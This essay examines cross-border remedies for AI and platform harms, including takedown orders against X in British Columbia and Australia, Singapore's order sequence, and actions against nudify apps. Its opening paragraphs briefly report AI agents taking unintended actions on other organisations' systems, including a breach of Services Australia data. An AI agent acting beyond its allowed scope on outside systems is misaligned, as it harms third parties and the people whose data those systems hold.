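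Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved. The reasons for withholding the names are good, but doing so means that an organisation, or a person whose data it holds, depends entirely on Anthropic having identified everyone correctly.

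The AI Act's incident rules would not have helped much. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, or within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities. Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office. But the duty depends on the postponed definition of high-risk systems, does not cover most general-purpose agents, and does not require anyone to tell the victim.

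Data protection law offers a better model. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to tell the regulator, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. If a similar limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agency would still have waited 57 days, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. A deadline that starts only when a company becomes aware of a breach also gives it a reason not to look. Providers that run agents on the open internet should therefore have to check the agents' logs within days for actions on other people's systems, and each notice should go to a contact who is on duty when it arrives.

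## How can a remedy reach a provider in another country?

A court can usually claim authority over a foreign company that deals with local people. Enforcing its orders is harder, because officials cannot seize the company's money or servers in another country without that country's help. A platform that sells advertising in the victim's country has business there that it could lose by disobeying, but a nudify app run from an unknown address may not.

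British Columbia's courts take a broad view of their authority over foreign companies. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from photographs it collected online. According to the law firm Osler, the province's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview to stop offering the service to clients in the province, and to make its best efforts to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it held. Clearview argued that provincial law did not apply to it and that the order was unenforceable. It lost in December 2024 and again on appeal. According to BLG (2026), another law firm, collecting residents' information is likely to create a sufficient connection with the province for its law to apply, even if the company has stopped doing business there.

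The same appeal court declined to enforce a clause in X's terms that sent disputes to California, so a man's defamation claim could go ahead in British Columbia (Potts, 2026, *Forum Selection Clause Overruled in Cross-Border Cyberlibel Case*).

Winning such a case does not guarantee payment. The US SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which helps winners enforce judgments across borders, does not cover defamation or privacy. This is less of a problem for Ashley MacIsaac than for most claimants, because Google has a large business in Canada.

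### The order against X

*Re X Corp* (2025), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the fullest test so far of a takedown order against a foreign platform. In March 2025 the tribunal's vice-chair, Eric Regehr, granted a protection order to a woman known as TR, whose intimate image someone had shared without her consent. The order required X to remove and delete the image. The province's Act treats altered images the same way, so a victim of a synthetic nude could get the same order.

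X geo-blocked the image instead. Geo-blocking hides a post from people in a chosen country, using their IP addresses to estimate where they are. X said it could not block a single province, so it blocked the image throughout Canada.

TR applied for a penalty on 8 April without a lawyer. X would not accept the papers through its online portal, and the tribunal's rules did not oblige it to. X did not file a response until 16 July. Meanwhile, one account kept posting the image, and X geo-blocked more posts on six dates between 23 April and 9 June, each time after TR had reported them.

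X argued that the province's power ends at its borders, so the order could only require geo-blocking. Regehr treated this as an attack on the constitutional validity of the Act, which the tribunal has no authority to consider. He therefore had to presume that the Act was valid and that he could make an order with worldwide effect. The remaining question was simple, because X had been ordered to remove the image and had done "something less".

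He also rejected X's claim to have made every reasonable effort. X could delete posts that broke its own terms, so there seemed to be no technical obstacle. He wrote that geo-blocking was "really not a solution at all", since TR knew that most of the world could still see the picture. Canadians could also see it by using a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

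### What the penalty cost X

The maximum penalty for a company is C$5,000 a day, up to C$100,000 for each penalty order. Regehr counted 92 days of non-compliance and imposed the full C$100,000. Without the cap, the maximum would have been C$460,000.

After the twentieth day, a provider that keeps disobeying owes nothing more until the victim applies again. TR's first application took about five months. If she had won a maximum penalty every five months, X would have paid about C$240,000 a year to keep the picture online outside Canada. TR would have had to apply each time, and the penalties go to the provincial government.

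X's C$100,000 fine was worth US$72,307, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's X faces Canadian fine for not removing non-consensual intimate images*. A company with annual revenue of US$2 billion takes in that much in about 19 minutes. X later put its legal fees for resisting a second penalty at roughly US$119,000, so it was willing to spend more on fighting that penalty than the amount of the first. Regehr thought large companies should face heavier penalties as a deterrent, but the cap limited what he could impose. A maximum of 5% of revenue, as in Australia's new law, would be US$100 million for a company with US$2 billion in revenue.

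### X's challenge and the second decision

In November 2025, X asked the province's Supreme Court to quash the penalty. According to The Canadian Press, its petition argued that if every country could issue worldwide orders, the most restrictive country would decide what everyone could see. It added that a hostile government might demand the removal of a Canadian prime minister's statements. TR called the petition an abuse of process. Attorney General Niki Sharma, who said in a Government of British Columbia statement that survivors "deserve real protection, not half measures," had the province join the case to defend its law.

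TR also asked the tribunal for a second C$100,000 penalty, but Regehr refused on 2 November 2026. X had supplied far more evidence this time, including an affidavit from a legal expert who thought the image would not be illegal in the United States. X also relied on comity, the principle that countries should respect each other's authority, which courts use when interpreting laws with effects abroad. Regehr found that X had still not met the strict terms of his order, but that geo-blocking now counted as "every reasonable effort". Steacy reports that Regehr regretted X's failure to present its full case the first time.

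It is less clear whether the first penalty still stands. After the November decision, The Canadian Press reported that Regehr was reversing it. Steacy, in a longer account, mentions only the refusal of a second penalty and says the court had not published a decision on X's petition. Steacy's version seems more likely, because a tribunal would not normally cancel a penalty that a higher court is already reviewing. Either way, the court could still decide whether the Act lets the tribunal order worldwide deletion, which would affect later victims whose pictures are on foreign platforms.

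### The Australian dispute

Australia had a similar dispute in 2024. On 15 April that year an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a church service in Sydney, and an 11-second video spread online. The next day the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. According to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*, Meta and Reddit deleted the posts the Commissioner had identified on their services. X agreed only to geo-block the 65 posts.

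eSafety won a temporary injunction on 22 April that required X to hide the posts from everyone. Three weeks later Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it, in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). He agreed with eSafety on one important point. Australian law counts material as removed only when nobody in Australia can reach it, and he read this to include people using VPNs. Only worldwide removal would achieve that.

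But X had to take only reasonable steps. Kennett thought it unreasonable for an Australian official to decide what people with no connection to Australia could see, and thought Parliament would have had to give such a power in clear words. He accepted that X could easily have justified deleting the posts voluntarily, and that doing so would not have broken American law.

Kennett also had practical reasons. The video was available on other sites, and the American law experts for both sides agreed that a US court would not enforce the injunction. He doubted eSafety's suggestion that even an unenforceable order might educate or deter X. eSafety dropped the court case in June 2024, so the ruling remains interim.

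| | Australia, 2024 | British Columbia, 2025 | British Columbia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Video of a stabbing | Intimate image | The same intimate image |
| **What X had to do** | Take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts | Remove and delete the image | Remove and delete the image |
| **Was geo-blocking enough?** | Yes, on an interim view | No | Enough to avoid a second penalty |
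| **Deciding point** | Comity limits what is "reasonable" | The order's plain words | Comity, and "every reasonable effort" |

Regehr appears to have drawn on the Australian ruling in 2026. The Canadian Press quotes him as saying a court had concluded that such an order would "govern a foreign corporation's operations in a foreign country", which is very close to Kennett's reasoning.

### Should removal be worldwide?

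Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, so a Canadian geo-block leaves the picture visible to almost everyone. The block is more useful than that figure suggests, because most people who know a Canadian victim live in Canada, but it does much less for someone with family or an employer abroad. People outside Canada can also copy the picture and post it again.

The objection that one country would govern everyone's speech is strongest for political statements and news, including the stabbing video. It is weaker for intimate images, because so many countries forbid publishing them without consent and the public loses little when one is removed. Sharma's position that such images have no place on any platform would not justify a worldwide ban on criticising a government. But countries define intimate images differently. British Columbia's law covers "nearly nude" pictures, which American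 law often does not.

Worldwide orders also cause conflicts between courts. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere, after an order limited to Canada had failed to stop the harm. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They're Both Wrong* recounts that Google then went to court in the United States, where judges found that the order conflicted with American law. Regehr decided in 2025 that the Google case did not help him because it concerned a court's general power to issue injunctions, whereas his power came from a statute.

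The law of the provider's own country may offer a better route to worldwide removal. The US Take It Down Act does not appear to limit removal requests to Americans. A Canadian whose picture meets the American definition could send X a request and have the picture deleted within 48 hours, with no dispute about Canadian authority. If X's expert was right about TR's picture, she may not be able to use this route.

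Even after a worldwide deletion, TR would have had to keep reporting copies, because accounts kept posting new ones and X acted only on those she reported. An order requiring X to find identical copies automatically, even only within Canada, would have spared her much of that work without raising any question of comity.

### Pressure without a local office

The simplest way to reach a foreign provider is to require it to have someone local. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services without an EU office to appoint a legal representative, whom regulators can hold liable for breaches. The AI Act has a similar rule for foreign providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models, though their representatives mainly keep documents and answer regulators. The new Product Liability Directive does more for victims, because a person injured by a foreign product can claim against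 its importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A patient harmed by an American company's warfarin app, for example, might not need to sue in the United States.

A country can block a platform that refuses to appoint a local representative, as Brazil did with X in 2024. X closed its Brazilian office that August during a dispute over orders to suspend accounts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered it to name a representative, and when it did not, he had internet providers block the platform. X gave in after 39 days, naming a representative, suspending the accounts and paying fines of 28.6 million reais (about US$5 million). Meanwhile, millions of Brazilians lost the service, and Moraes threatened to fine anyone who reached it through a VPN.

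Internet providers usually block a site by refusing to look up its address or carry its traffic, so users can get round the block and the operator can move to a new address. Blocking works better against a large service whose operator wants to keep its users than against a small site that can quickly change its name.

Cutting off a provider's income can be more effective. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of child abuse and rape. Within days the site removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library. The card companies acted voluntarily, but British law now lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service that breaks online safety rules.

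Personal liability can reach a foreign provider's managers when they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, in August 2024 on suspicion of complicity in crimes on the platform, including the spread of child abuse images. The next month Telegram said it would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. It also removed 25 sexual deepfake videos at the request of South Korea's regulator. Telegram had resisted such requests for years, though the arrest was probably not the only reason it changed. Authoritarian governments would also want the power to arrest managers for what users post, so it needs narrow limits.

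### Singapore's sequence of orders

Singapore combines several of these measures in one procedure. The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex* sets out the orders that might apply if, for example, a stranger posted a synthetic nude of a woman in Singapore on a forum run from abroad.

| | Who receives the order | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Stop communication direction** | The person who posted the picture | Make it inaccessible in Singapore |
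| **2. Access disabling direction** | The forum | Make it inaccessible in Singapore |
| **3. Access blocking order** | Internet providers in Singapore | Block the forum, or part of it |
| **4. App removal order** | App stores | Stop distributing the forum's app in Singapore |

The commission can start with either of the first two directions. The last two are for when a platform has ignored a direction, and blocking can also be used when an administrator has. Ignoring a direction is a crime, but a conviction in Singapore may not deter a foreign forum. Internet providers and app stores do business there and will comply with orders. The Parliament of Singapore's *Online Criminal Harms Bill* (2023) already contained similar blocking and app-removal orders. The commission opened only in June 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the threat of a block works in cases of image abuse.

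The commission has wider powers over six named services: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and the local HardwareZone forums. It can order them to disable identical copies and future posts of the same material, and to restrict new accounts that an abuser opens. TR lacked this help. The commission can also require the services to collect information that might identify a user, even if they do not hold it.

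A victim can also send a notice herself under the statutory torts, and 12 services must respond by fixed deadlines. These are six hours if an image shows exposed genitals, the anal region or a woman's breasts, 24 hours for other intimate images and images of child abuse, and 48 hours for other harms. Telegram, Reddit and WhatsApp are among these 12 but not on the commission's shorter list, so the commission can order Telegram to disable one picture but not to look for copies.

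Every order covers only access by people in Singapore. This avoids the argument that X made in Canada, but it leaves Singaporean victims similarly still exposed abroad. Blocking a whole forum over one picture would also penalize all its other users, so the commission will probably block whole sites only if they exist mainly to host abuse.

Singapore's rules cover sharing, so they may not apply to an app that delivers a fake nude only to the customer who ordered it. The commission could act once the customer posted the picture, but it would then be acting against the picture rather than the app.

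### Action against nudify services

Authorities elsewhere have gone after the tools themselves, with partial success.

| Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco's city attorney sued in August 2024** | 16 nudify sites, some run from Europe | By mid-2025 ten had closed or were no longer available in California |
| **Australia's eSafety issued a formal warning in September 2025** | The British provider of two services | It withdrew certain services from Australia |
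| **Italy's data protection authority restricted the use of Italians' data in October 2025** | Clothoff, run by a company in the British Virgin Islands | The order protects people in Italy only |
| **Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access in January 2026** | Grok | Both restored access within about three weeks, after promises of safeguards |

The 16 sites in the San Francisco case had drawn about 200 million visits in six months, so closing or blocking ten of them was a real gain. But a provider that withdraws from one place can keep its customers everywhere else, and a user with a VPN can still reach it. A man in Australia could also have a friend abroad make the picture for him. The people in the pictures received no money from any of these actions.

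The Grok blocks seem to have worked fairly well because xAI wanted access to both countries. In mid-January, with several governments threatening action, X said it would geo-block Grok's ability to put real people into bikinis and similar clothing wherever that was illegal. This applied the remedy from TR's case to a tool. Anyone in a country without such a law could still make such a picture of a woman in a country that had one.

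Private companies have sometimes been quicker than regulators. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed permanently after a service provider cut it off. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company in the city's courts to stop it advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. Suing where the provider is based avoids having to enforce a foreign judgment, but few victims could afford it.

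App stores are a natural place to intervene because two companies run most of them. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps in January 2026 after campaigners identified about 100. Australia's Online Safety Act already allows app-removal and link-deletion orders, according to the law firm Linklaters, and the 2026 law extends such orders to nudify apps. But web-based services do not need an app store, and nobody can remove an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded.

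### American resistance

The most serious opposition to foreign orders comes from the United States, where most large providers are based. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose fines and rules burden American technology companies. In May the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials it accused of censoring Americans. In July the Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes, the judge who had blocked X in Brazil. It lifted them in December.

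Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that estimated Grok's output a few weeks later. Measures like these may deter many other officials and researchers.

American sites have also sued foreign authorities. The video platform Rumble and Trump Media, the president's company, sued Moraes in Florida in February 2025. The judge found an injunction unnecessary because nobody had served Moraes's orders through the proper treaty channels and the companies did not have to obey them in the United States. In August 2025 the message boards 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that British online safety rules cannot bind American companies with no operations in Britain. Ofcom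 fined 4chan £20,000 in October for ignoring a request for information, and 4chan refused to pay.

The companies have a fair point that a site lawful where it operates should not have to follow the speech rules of every country where someone can open it. That argument is weaker when a company sells services or advertising in the country concerned, or when the order affects only people there. American law also reaches abroad. In 2012 American authorities seized the domain names of Megaupload, a file-sharing company based in Hong Kong, and the Take It Down Act does not exempt foreign platforms that serve Americans.

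Platforms have mostly lost legal challenges to regulators in the regulators' own countries. X lost a High Court case in which it accused Ireland's media regulator of exceeding its powers in dealing with user complaints, according to the Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). In Britain, Meta, X and TikTok failed to show that Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation were too burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

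Australia's appeal court ruled that X had to answer a notice about child abuse material that eSafety had sent to Twitter, Inc. a month before that company merged into X Corp. The merger took place in another country, but it did not cancel the duty to answer. The eSafety Commissioner's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that X also had to pay eSafety's costs. None of these cases involved making a platform change what people in other countries could see, which eSafety had tried and failed to do in 2024.

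### Cooperation between regulators

Online safety regulators from Australia, Britain, Ireland and Fiji founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in 2022, and others have since joined. Members exchange information and try to make their rules more consistent. This saves work and makes it harder for a company to give regulators conflicting accounts. But the network cannot issue orders, and a removal notice from one member has no legal force in another member's country.

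Regulators can cooperate on a case and still lack the means to enforce their decisions, as happened with Clearview. Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated the company jointly with three provinces and found in 2021 that it had broken the law. Clearview had already left the Canadian market but would not delete its pictures of Canadians, and litigation in British Columbia lasted into 2026. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined the company more than €90 million in total, but it has no office in the EU and disputed their authority over it. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

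Police have better tools, because they can arrest people in their own countries on evidence from elsewhere. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child abuse. The main suspect, a Dane, had run a website where people paid to see the material. Such cooperation works when every country involved treats the conduct as a serious crime, and few would put the same effort into investigating a fake nude of one adult.

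For those cases, regulators could refer victims to each other. If eSafety or British Columbia's victim support service found that a picture on an American platform counted as intimate under American law, its staff could help the victim file a Take It Down request. If the platform ignored the request, they could pass the file to the FTC, which can seek a penalty and collect it without another country's court. The victim would still depend on the FTC's willingness to act, and a picture that is intimate only under her own country's law would stay online abroad.
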